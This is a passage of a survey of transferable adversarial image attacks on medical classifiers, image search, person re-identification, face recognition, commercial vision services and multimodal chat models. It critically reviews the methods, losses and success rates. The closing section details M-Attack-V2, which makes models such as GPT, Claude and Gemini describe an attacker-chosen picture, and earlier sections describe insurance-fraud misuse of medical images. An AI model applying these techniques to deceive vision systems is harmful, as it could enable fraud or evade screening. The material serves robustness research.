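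The X-ray results are more mixed. When the target is pretrained and has a different architecture from the surrogate, its performance falls from 0.78 to 0.50 if the surrogate is also pretrained and to 0.59 if it isn't. Shared pretraining therefore accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.28 drop. On pathology images, shared pretraining doesn't improve transfer between different architectures. When the architectures match, perturbations transfer better between randomly initialised networks than between pretrained ones.

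Two pretrained networks with the same architecture started from identical weights, while the randomly initialised networks each started from different weights. The same-architecture rows therefore can't separate the effect of identical starting weights from that of features learned on ImageNet. An Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121 can't share weights, so the different-architecture rows are better evidence that the learned features help attacks transfer.

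Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretraining's effect on transfer depends on how much of its ImageNet training a network retains. Pretraining raised clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal images, 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on pathology images, and its effect on transfer followed the same order. Three datasets are too few to confirm this idea, but it would explain why pretraining affects transfer so much in some medical models and hardly at all in others.

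### Keeping the training images private

In a second experiment, the attacker had images of different patients from the same dataset. All networks in the next table started from random weights.

| Architectures | Surrogate's training images | Retina | X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same as the target's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | A separate set of about the same size | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
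| Same | Half of the separate set | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as the target's | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | A separate set of about the same size | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the separate set | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Private data gives some protection, especially if the architectures match. If they differ, it makes a clear difference only for retinal images.

The third experiment resembles the situation of a hospital that has few images of its own. The target model was trained on a tenth of the usual training set, or about 3,900 photographs in the case of retinal images. The surrogate model was trained on about ten times as many images, all from other patients.

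| Starting weights of both networks | Attack | Retina | X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | None | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

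The attack hardly affects the randomly initialised networks, but the retinal one was not much better than guessing even without it. A hospital in this position needs pretraining to get a useful retinal classifier, but pretraining also exposes the classifier to attack. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers consider avoiding standard pretrained networks where this doesn't reduce accuracy much. Even with the full retinal training set, avoiding pretraining would have lowered AUC from 0.94 to 0.86.

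### Why medical models can look easier to attack than they are

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks with full access to their weights. A PGD attack with a budget of 1 lowered accuracy to 0% on retinal images and X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. They conclude that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, where they say attacks often need a budget above 8.

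The comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks. Reaching one chosen answer among 1,000 classes is much harder than causing any error, but with only two classes, any error gives the other answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Having only two classes doesn't itself make a network weak, though. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of X-ray classes from two to four, accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fell from 16% to 3%.

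They blame the weakness mainly on using very large networks for simple tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They also found that complex textures in some medical images draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease.

Smooth areas affect how well a perturbation stays hidden. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations with the same budget were easiest to see on X-rays, and suggest that differences in colour, contrast and uniformity between kinds of image may be responsible. An attack that must get past a radiologist may therefore have to stay within a smaller budget on X-rays than on tissue images. In the team's transfer tests, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective, so the tiny budgets that suffice with full access to the model are a poor guide to what an attacker without that access would need.

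Ma and colleagues also found the attacks easy to detect. A simple detector that used the network's own deep features separated clean from attacked images with an AUC above 98% in every test. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. The perturbations shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant regions, which produced unusual features. However, none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks concentrated on the diseased region might fool both the network and the detector.

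Some reported success rates may not measure the effect of an attack. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report black-box success rates of 76 to 79% for transfer between convolutional networks and 91 to 93% between transformers on four medical datasets. These rates barely changed as the perturbation budget rose from 2 to 32. The networks had ImageNet weights and no fine-tuning on medical images, so they had never learned to make the diagnoses. Curl and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success and don't report accuracy before the attack. Most of the "successes" were probably errors that the networks would have made anyway.

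### Pathology foundation models

Newer pathology systems often use a foundation model trained on huge numbers of tissue images instead of photographs. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a universal pattern called UTAP against one of these models, UNI2-h. Computing the pattern from 900 patches of colorectal tissue, with a budget of 20, took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Like X-Transfer, UTAP minimises the cosine similarity between an image's features with and without the pattern.

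UTAP lowered the accuracy of a tissue classifier built on UNI2-h to 12%, about the same as guessing among nine classes. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 97% to 26% on Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% on Prov-GigaPath, two models from other developers. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect. On tumour images from another collection, UTAP lowered accuracy by about 20%.

This is strong transfer between separately trained models, but UTAP still needs tissue images, so it doesn't show that photographs would work. The seven models are also similar in that all are transformers, and the pattern often contains a visible grid that matches the patches into which they divide an image. Wang and colleagues hid random parts of the input during optimisation and limited how far the gradients could exploit UNI2-h's attention. Without these measures, the pattern worked better on UNI2-h and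 worse on the other models. Pulfer and colleagues found little transfer between general-purpose foundation models, but they used a smaller budget of 8, which may explain part of the difference.

### Who would attack a medical model?

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes several possible motives for attacking medical models. A company might want better results from a drug trial, and a doctor might want to get a patient treatment that an algorithm would refuse. Another motive is insurance fraud. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a classifier says it looks like melanoma, a dishonest clinic could submit a slightly perturbed picture of a patient's harmless mole. Unlike a picture of another patient's melanoma, it would still pass if the insurer checked whose skin it showed. Because doctors often disagree about borderline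 cases, an auditor might not be able to prove the classifier wrong.

A clinic like this has plenty of medical images and doesn't need everyday photographs. But it can't see the insurer's model, so the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues are more relevant to this threat than those by Minagi and colleagues. Photo-based patterns would be more useful to an outsider who has a hospital's published weights but no scans. The outsider would also need a way to alter images before the network receives them.

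Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues said in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, though manipulation of billing codes was common. Replying to critics in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator using such systems for approvals. He ranked adversarial attacks far below problems such as models failing on new groups of patients. He thought doctors would hesitate to submit another patient's image, but many would be comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several genuine ones. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still illustrates the danger with possible cases, such as a fraudulent claim or a scan that slips past automated screening.

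One proposed safeguard stores a digital fingerprint of each image at capture so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee (2019) objects in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that doctors also adjust inputs to correct a system's mistakes. If nobody knows the true diagnosis, an outsider can't tell such a correction from an attack, and the safeguard would block both. It would also miss the simplest manipulation that Finlayson and colleagues describe, in which a dermatologist holds the camera at whatever angle gives the desired answer.

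## Do they fool image search, person re-identification and face recognition?

An image search engine turns the query image into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of its stored images, and returns the closest ones, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Face recognition and person re-identification, which looks for the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras, work in much the same way. The people these systems have to match usually don't appear in the training data. To change the result, an attacker has to move the embedding of the query or of the stored images. X-Transfer did this when it disrupted CLIP's search for captions.

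### Moving a vector

The attacker can push an embedding away from its matches or pull it towards another image's. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, give a loss for each. Let h(x) be the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. To push the perturbed image x′ away from the original, the attacker minimises

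h(x′) · h(x) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

To pull it towards a chosen image t, the attacker minimises

1 − h(x′) · h(t) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The last term penalises large changes to the pixels. Other attacks use a fixed perturbation budget instead.

For example, suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the clean query's embedding is (1, 0). The table shows the query's similarity to three stored images before and after each of two possible attacks.

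| Stored image | Embedding | Clean query (1, 0) | Moved to (0.8, −0.6) | Moved to (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the same person | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| B, a stranger | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| C, another stranger | (0, −1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The first attack changes the ranking from A, B, C to B, C, A, and average precision falls from 1 to 1/3. The second attack makes the match with A perfect. Both new embeddings have a similarity of 0.8 to the original, so the push loss is the same for both attacks. The pull loss with C as the goal is 0.4 for the first attack and 1.6 for the second. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and most directions away from the query also lead away from its matches, so the push loss usually works better than it does here.

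### One pattern against image search

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, made universal patterns to attack six image search networks, each pairing one of three backbones with one of two pooling methods. Pooling reduces each channel of the last feature map to a single number. All six networks started from ImageNet weights and were fine-tuned on tourist photographs. The tests used pictures of buildings in Oxford and Paris.

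A loss that attacks the ranking worked better than one that attacks labels. On a ResNet-101 network, a pattern trained to push images out of their clusters, much as an attack on a classifier would, lowered mAP on the Oxford images from 86 to 68, while one trained to reverse the ranking lowered it to 32.

The ranking patterns reduced the search performance of the networks they were made on by 61% on average. The reduction was 54% for a network with the same backbone but different pooling, and only 16% for one with a different backbone.

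Li and colleagues also made patterns using public ImageNet networks that had not been trained for image search. The next table shows the relative performance loss for two of the targets.

| Where the pattern came from | AlexNet target | VGG-16 target |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, same architecture | 6% | 2% |
| Search networks with other backbones | 14–16% | 11–22% |
| ImageNet network, same architecture | 33% | 29% |
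| Copy trained to imitate the target's rankings | 40% | 45% |
| The target itself | 57% | 64% |

A network built for another task but with the target's architecture is a better surrogate than a search network with a different backbone. This fits the results for detectors, and in both cases part of the advantage may come from shared starting weights rather than the architecture. The untrained network also serves as a rough noise baseline, and its patterns have almost no effect.

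Image size also matters. A pattern made at a fixed size of 362 × 362 reduced the AlexNet target's performance by 17%, compared with 57% for one made while randomly resizing the images. In a test on Google Images with 100 photographs, 63% of the original results disappeared after the attack. This test has no noise baseline, and a search engine may return different pictures after any small change to the query.

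### Searching with a flower

Tolias and colleagues wanted to let people check whether a private photograph is in a search engine's index without uploading it. They perturb an unrelated picture, such as a flower, until its embedding matches the private photograph's. Most of their experiments set λ to 0 and don't limit the change to the picture, so the results aren't comparable with those of attacks that limit the perturbation's size.

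The user may not know how the engine pools its features. MAC pooling takes the maximum of each channel, SPoC in effect takes the average, and GeM takes the cube root of the average cube. A channel with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 gives 4, 1 and 2.5, while one with four 4s gives 4 under all three methods. Two images can therefore match under one method and not another. The effect was small in practice, as flowers made for GeM lost at most 1.3 points of mAP with three other pooling methods and 4.4 points with SPoC. Matching the histogram of values in each channel, which covers every method that ignores position, kept the loss below 1 point for all five methods.

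Not knowing the engine's image size harms the attack more. With ResNet-18 and the Paris images, when the engine shrank images to 512 pixels, the real query scored 49.7 and the flower only 29.0. The perturbation consists mostly of fine detail, which resizing alters. Blurring the image during optimisation raised the flower's score to 37.8.

The method failed on a network that wasn't used to make the images. It aims to make a picture of a flower retrieve the same results as a real query, but flowers made for AlexNet and ResNet-18 together scored 6.6 on VGG-16, where the real queries scored 54.0. All three networks had been trained on ImageNet, so sharing training images wasn't enough for the attack to transfer. As with classifiers, transfer is harder when the attack aims for one particular result.

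### Making strangers look closer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, train a perturbation generator with a loss aimed directly at the ranking. If s stands for images of strangers and m for other images of the same person, the main term to minimise is

[max_s ‖h(x′) − h(s)‖² − min_m ‖h(x′) − h(m)‖² + Δ]₊

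The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The term reaches zero once the furthest stranger is at least Δ closer than the nearest correct match. In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the two distances is 1.6 for the clean query, −0.64 after the first attack and 3.2 after the second. This loss therefore distinguishes the two attacks, which had the same push loss.

With a budget of 16 and full access to the target, the attack lowered the rank-1 accuracy of AlignedReID, a re-identification network, from 91.8% to 1.4% on Market-1501, a dataset of 1,501 people filmed by six cameras. A generator trained on another dataset, CUHK03, lowered it only to 34.3%. Wang and colleagues call the cross-dataset attack almost as good as the white-box one, which is hard to reconcile with these two figures. A generator trained on Market-1501 transferred better, lowering rank-1 accuracy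 on CUHK03 from 61.5% to 4.9%.

Random noise alone can considerably weaken these networks. In a test with a budget of 40 that altered only some of the pixels, uniform random noise lowered AlignedReID to 51%, while the learned perturbation lowered it to 40%. There is no such comparison at a budget of 16.

### A pattern rehearsed on a second dataset

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, make a universal pattern, called MetaAttack, that has to prove itself on a second dataset during training. Each update has three steps:

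1. Compute the loss of the current pattern δ on a real dataset and take a trial step, which gives δ′.
2. Compute the loss of δ′ on PersonX, a set of computer-generated pedestrians with varied poses, lighting and backgrounds.
3. Go back to δ and update it with the gradient of both losses together.

The second loss does little to reinforce a change that helps only on the first dataset. The table gives mAP with a perturbation budget of 8. Each heading lists the surrogate's dataset, then the target's. DukeMTMC has eight cameras, and MSMT17 has fifteen.

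| Attack | DukeMTMC to Market | DukeMTMC to MSMT17 | Market to DukeMTMC | Market to MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 42.3 | 66.7 | 42.3 |
| Mis-ranking generator | 28.2 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 11.1 |
| Universal pattern of Li and colleagues | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| MetaAttack | 4.9 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 3.4 |

Most of this strength doesn't come from the rehearsal, because a pattern trained on DukeMTMC alone, with the same basic losses, already lowered mAP on MSMT17 from 42.3 to 5.6. The surrogate and target also had the same architecture with a ResNet-50 backbone, so they differed mainly in their datasets.

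The queries that survived the attack often showed people who were partly hidden, or whose clothes looked a different colour from one camera to another. A later version of the attack, in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (2022), adds colour distortions that imitate these differences.

### Dataset or architecture?

Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, changed the dataset and the architecture separately. They retrained older attacks, including several generators originally made for classifiers, against a single ResNet-50 on DukeMTMC. MUAP is the universal pattern from *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (2019), and MetaAttack is the 2022 version without its colour distortions. Their own attack, MTGA, used three surrogates and three datasets. The figures are mAP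 with a budget of 8. The first column is for one network, and the other two are averages over eight networks.

| Attack | New dataset only | New architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
| MetaAttack | 4.2 | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| BIA | 14.8 | 43.6 | 59.9 |
| LTP | 9.1 | 30.5 | 57.3 |
| CDA | 13.3 | 21.1 | 53.7 |
| GAP | 10.4 | 23.9 | 51.6 |
| Mis-ranking generator | 26.9 | 17.5 | 43.1 |
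| MUAP | 19.3 | 19.9 | 39.8 |
| PDCL | 7.4 | 19.0 | 38.7 |
| MTGA | 10.8 | 7.7 | 23.3 |

MetaAttack works almost perfectly on a new dataset but poorly against a new architecture, so its success in the earlier tests depended on the attacker having guessed the target's architecture. Most of the other attacks show the same pattern less sharply, but the mis-ranking generator is an exception. When both the dataset and the architecture change, all eight older attacks leave the target with at least half of its original mAP.

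It is also surprising that the BIA and LTP generators do worse here than GAP and CDA, since they did better on birds, cars and aircraft. Bian and colleagues suggest that the losses of all four were designed for classification and don't suit retrieval. That can't be the whole explanation, because BIA and LTP attack features and use no class scores.

MTGA's training resembles MetaAttack's. Each round trains the generator on one surrogate and dataset, then tests the result on a different pair. MTGA also erases random blocks of the perturbation so that the generator can't rely on one part of the body. But much of its lead over MUAP comes from the extra models and data. With the same three surrogates and datasets, MUAP lowered mAP to 29.1, closing about two thirds of the gap.

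Transformers held up better than most of the convolutional targets, as they did in the classification tests. Under MTGA, two of the transformers still had mAP scores of 38 and 41, and the mAP of a re-identification network built on CLIP fell from 90 to 47.

In all these tests, the attacker edits the query image. A pedestrian can't edit a security camera's picture, so an attacker would need access to the video feed or the search software.

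### Cloaking faces

People do control the photographs they post online. Face recognition companies collect such photographs as a gallery of known people and compare new pictures, called probes, with them. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, offer a tool that perturbs photographs before their owner posts them, so that later pictures of the same person no longer match. It maximises

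(1/2n) Σᵢ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The fᵢ are n = 4 face recognition networks. A finds the face, aligns it and shrinks it to 112 × 112 pixels, as a real system would. G is a blur, which makes the perturbation smoother and harder to filter out. LPIPS uses features from a network trained on ImageNet to estimate how different two images look. LowKey has no fixed perturbation budget, and its changes can show up as spots or altered texture on the skin.

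To choose the four surrogates, the team made perturbations with each of eight networks and tested them on all the others. The networks combined two backbone families (ResNet and a variant called IR), two depths and two training losses. Without perturbations, the right person was among the 50 closest matches 97% of the time. The perturbations cut this rank-50 accuracy to 12% on average when the surrogate and target came from the same backbone family, and to 31% when they didn't. All eight networks were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, so these tests don't cover transfer to a network with different training data.

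The tests on commercial services are more demanding, because their owners don't disclose how they work. The gallery contained photographs of 530 celebrities, and the tool had altered every gallery photograph of 100 of them. The table shows how often each service recognised those 100 people. Fawkes is an older cloaking tool, used here at its strongest setting.

| Service | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
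|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes looks much more effective when only the closest match counts. It made almost no difference on lists of suspects, which investigators often use.

LowKey protects large photographs less well. In a smaller test with full-size images of ten people, Amazon's service found the right person among the 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time, and Microsoft's service never did. A slightly heavier penalty on visible changes also weakened the protection, raising Amazon's rank-50 accuracy in the main test from 2.4% to 17.2%. Because these systems look for the closest stored image, a single unprotected photograph in the gallery could identify someone.

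### Why later models can undo the protection

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Once a company has copied a perturbed photograph, the photograph's owner can't change the perturbation in that copy, but the company can try every new model on it. Faces change slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can identify them at 30, so the protection fails if even one model that appears in the meantime resists the perturbation.

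This had already happened to Fawkes, which came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a network released in March 2021. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces, although CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. LowKey's failure is expected from the evidence on transfer, since CLIP was a transformer with different pretraining and different face images from LowKey's surrogates. Fawkes's failure is more damaging because its later version used a ResNet surrogate trained on the same face collection as MagFace, also a ResNet, and the main difference between the two networks was the training loss.

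A company that doesn't want to wait can train its network on photographs altered by the cloaking tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photographs of celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, then fine-tuned a face network to recognise each person in both the original and the altered versions. The network then recognised other users of the tools with high accuracy. A separate detector picked out altered photographs almost perfectly, so a company could set them aside.

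The Amazon and Microsoft results suggest that cloaking can still work very well against a service that has not adapted. But users can't see which model a company runs or when it changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would otherwise have kept their pictures private will post them because they trust the tool. They think only legislation can solve the problem. Cherepanova and colleagues had themselves warned that specially designed systems might get around LowKey, and advised users to remain cautious.

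The advantage shifts from the company to the attacker when the attacker perturbs the probe instead of the gallery. The company then has to commit to a model first, and the attacker can adapt the perturbation to it.

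## Do these perturbations fool commercial vision services?

Google, Amazon, Alibaba and other companies sell online image analysis. Customers send a picture and receive labels, bounding boxes or text, but can't inspect the model. LowKey fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognition, but services that analyse any kind of picture are harder to attack and test.

Companies usually keep the architecture and training data of their commercial vision models secret. They may also resize or compress each picture before analysing it, and they can change models at any time. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that Amazon says its Rekognition service continues to learn from new data. An attack's success rate therefore applies only to the service as it was when tested.

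A commercial service's labels can also differ from the ones a test expects. When Mao and colleagues sent Rekognition a picture of the digit zero, it returned the labels "text", "number" and "symbol", each with over 96% confidence. All three are correct, but a test that looked for "zero" would count the result as an error.

### Clarifai in 2016

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested Clarifai's image classifier on 100 ImageNet photographs, each perturbed to elicit a chosen wrong label. One version of the attack used VGG-16 as the surrogate, and another used four ImageNet classifiers together.

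Clarifai gave labels irrelevant to the photograph for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the four-network images. Its labels were close to the attacker's chosen label for 2% and 18%, respectively. For example, it labelled a picture of rose hips as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" when the attack's target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument. On public ImageNet classifiers not used as surrogates, the four-network attack produced the chosen label for 11 to 46% of images, a range that includes Clarifai's 18%.

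These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change to pixel values of about 24 for the VGG-16 attack and 31 for the four-network attack. A perturbation budget of 16 limits that change to at most 16. The larger changes may explain part of the four-network attack's advantage. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether labels were irrelevant or close to the target, and they report no test of random noise on Clarifai. On the public classifiers, noise did much less damage than the attacks and never produced the chosen label.

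### Four Google functions in 2019

Lu and colleagues tested dispersion reduction, which flattens a surrogate model's middle-layer features, on four functions of Google Cloud Vision. They used 100 images per dataset and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows how much performance remained after each attack, counting Google's answers on the clean images as 100%. MI-FGSM and DIM are label-based attacks.

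| Function | MI-FGSM, VGG-16 | DIM, VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction, VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels (top label) | 41% | 39% | 23% | 25% |
| Object detection (mAP) | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Explicit-content detection | 62% | 57% | 35% | 31% |
| Finding text (average precision) | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| Reading words | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% | 9.5% |

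The explicit-content result is the most convincing. All the pictures came from a collection of explicit images, so the right answer was clear. The attack stopped Google from rating about two thirds of them as likely or very likely to be adult content. The label result is harder to interpret because only the top label counted. If Google labeled a picture "dog" before the attack and "mammal" afterwards, the score would fall even though both labels are correct.

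Lu and colleagues kept the samples small because Google charges for each query. With 100 images, a measured 23% is compatible with a true figure of about 16% to 32%, and 35% with about 26% to 45%. The differences between the two surrogates are therefore mostly too small to mean much. The rival attacks also ran for only 20 steps, a setting that understated their strength against public detectors.

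The tests lack a noise baseline, which matters most for reading words. Even MI-FGSM, which is designed only to change an ImageNet label, left just 16% of words readable, so small print may be vulnerable to almost any perturbation of this size.

### Four services in 2022

Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and perturbed each in 180 ways, which gave 36,000 images. The 180 ways combined nine attacks with several surrogates: ResNets of three depths, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Some ResNets started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights, and some were trained on augmented or adversarial images. The budget was 25.5, large enough to leave faintly visible noise.

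The team read the labels each service returned for the clean photographs and listed by hand those that fitted each class. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose confidence scores tend to be lower. An attack counted as successful if no listed label remained above the threshold.

This method can undercount successes. For example, the list for "baseball" included "sports", so a service that answered only "sports" was still counted as correct. The method can also overcount successes, because the rates include any photographs that the service got wrong before the attack.

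The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The FGSM rows are estimates from the regressions that Mao and colleagues fitted to their results. For the noise row, the team randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 25.5, and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times.

| Perturbation | Google | Baidu | Amazon | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine attacks, ResNet surrogates | 23% | 19% | 7% | 6% |
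| FGSM, ResNet surrogates (estimate) | 30% | 26% | 14% | 14% |
| FGSM, VGG-16 surrogate (estimate) | 45% | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Random noise that fooled a surrogate | 39% | 37% | 17% | 25% |

On every service, the noise did more damage than the average attack. That average includes three attacks that search for the smallest perturbation able to fool the surrogate, and these hardly transferred. But FGSM's perturbations are about as large as the noise, and with ResNet surrogates FGSM still seems to have done worse than the noise. With VGG-16, FGSM's estimated lead over the noise is only 5 to 12 points. Using the surrogate to select the noise helped somewhat, but this required no gradients. Much of the success in this study may therefore come from the size of the perturbations.

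Mao and colleagues present the noise result as evidence that overall size matters more than the largest change to any pixel. Across their attacks, success had a correlation above 0.8 with the overall size of the perturbation and at most 0.41 with the largest change. They also checked several other findings from laboratory studies:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
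| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than attacks that minimise the perturbation | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never produce the chosen label | Held in part: the surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3 to 10% of answers |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Did not hold for objects: ResNet depth made no difference, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| VGG surrogates transfer well and others rarely do | Did not hold: no family was best throughout |
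| Fooling the surrogate by a wider margin in its raw scores helps | Did not hold: the margin between its probabilities was a better guide |

The 3 to 10% rate for wrong labels is weaker evidence of control than it seems. On Alibaba's service, the surrogate's wrong label appeared for 9.7% of images, but the correct label disappeared for only 6.4%, so at least a third of those wrong labels appeared alongside a correct one. Mao and colleagues don't report how often the same labels appear for clean photographs.

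ImageNet pretraining made little difference. Starting the surrogates from ImageNet weights lowered the success rate and raised the rate of matching wrong labels, each by about 2 points. If the services had relied heavily on the same public weights, pretrained surrogates should have had a clear advantage, as they did on retinal images. This is only indirect evidence against such reliance, since the other surrogates also learned from ImageNet photographs.

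Perturbations also worked better on photographs that the surrogate had misclassified from the start. Mao and colleagues recommend such images for testing a service's robustness, but many of them may have been difficult for the services to classify even without a perturbation.

The average attack was less successful in a second test, which classified faces as male or female. It changed 3 to 8% of results for women and 4 to 12% for men on Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Google didn't offer this function.

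### Multimodal models in 2026

Newer commercial models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, accept a picture and answer in sentences. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attack them with M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The attack is meant to make the model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. It perturbs the original so that four public CLIP encoders embed random crops of it close to the chosen picture. The usual budget is 16.

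Free text has no fixed list of answers, so Zhao and colleagues use two scores. For the first, a language model rates how well the answer matches the chosen picture, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success. The second checks whether the answer contains at least 25%, 50% or 100% of the keywords that people wrote for the chosen picture. If the keywords are "dog", "running", "beach" and "ball", an answer that mentions a dog on a beach contains half of them, so it passes the 25% and 50% levels but not the 100% level.

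Most tests start from everyday photographs. Zhao and colleagues also started from chest X-rays and overhead images of the ground, keeping the chosen pictures the same. The table gives success rates on three older models, first by the language model's rating and then by the strictest keyword test.

| Original pictures | GPT-4o: rating | GPT-4o: all keywords | Claude 3.7: rating | Claude 3.7: all keywords | Gemini 2.5: rating | Gemini 2.5: all keywords |
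|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 99% | 40% | 67% | 11% | 97% | 22% |
| Overhead images | 93% | 24% | 73% | 9% | 97% | 22% |
| Chest X-rays | 97% | 27% | 83% | 21% | 95% | 33% |

The attack works about as well on X-rays and overhead images as on everyday photographs. On Claude 3.7 it works better on X-rays, perhaps because they contain few recognisable objects to compete with the chosen picture. Perturbation size alone can't explain these results, since an older attack, AttackVLM, succeeded on at most 3% of the X-rays and overhead images.

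We can infer little about medical diagnosis from this result. The attack makes a general-purpose model describe an X-ray as an unrelated everyday scene, an error a doctor would notice at once. Changing "pneumonia" to "normal" would be more dangerous, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

The two scores also differ widely. On everyday photographs, 99% of GPT-4o's answers pass the rating, but only 40% contain every keyword. Many of the answers that pass therefore share only some of the chosen picture's content.

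### Which surrogates work?

Zhao and colleagues chose the four CLIP encoders by comparing results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, so the attack was partly fitted to the models in the table above. In that comparison, a pair of DINOv2 encoders, which learned from images without text, succeeded on 91% of pictures with GPT-4o and 81% with Gemini 2.5, but only 5% with Claude 3.7. Two CLIP encoders that divide images into larger patches reached 70% on Claude 3.7. An attacker who had tested surrogates only on GPT-4o could easily have chosen a pair that fails on Claude.

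Newer models are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the encoders. The next table gives results for everyday photographs. The larger sample has 1,000 pairs of original and chosen pictures.

| Model | Rating, 100 pairs | All keywords, 100 pairs | Rating, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 18% | 61% |
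| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 35% | 88% |

The larger sample gives lower success rates on all five models tested. Small samples add uncertainty, and so does an inconsistency in the paper, which reports both 76% and 58% for GPT-6 Luna in tests that appear to use the same settings. Adding DINOv2 and a small multimodal model to the surrogates raised success rates on the three GPT-6 models to between 73% and 83%.

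The attack weakens as the perturbation budget shrinks. At a budget of 4, it succeeded on 13 to 20% of images against the GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on 57% against Grok 4.7. When people looked for signs of tampering, they identified 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8.

Reasoning about the picture gave little protection. The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes detected suspicious visual artefacts but still described the picture the attacker had chosen.

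### Filtering and updates

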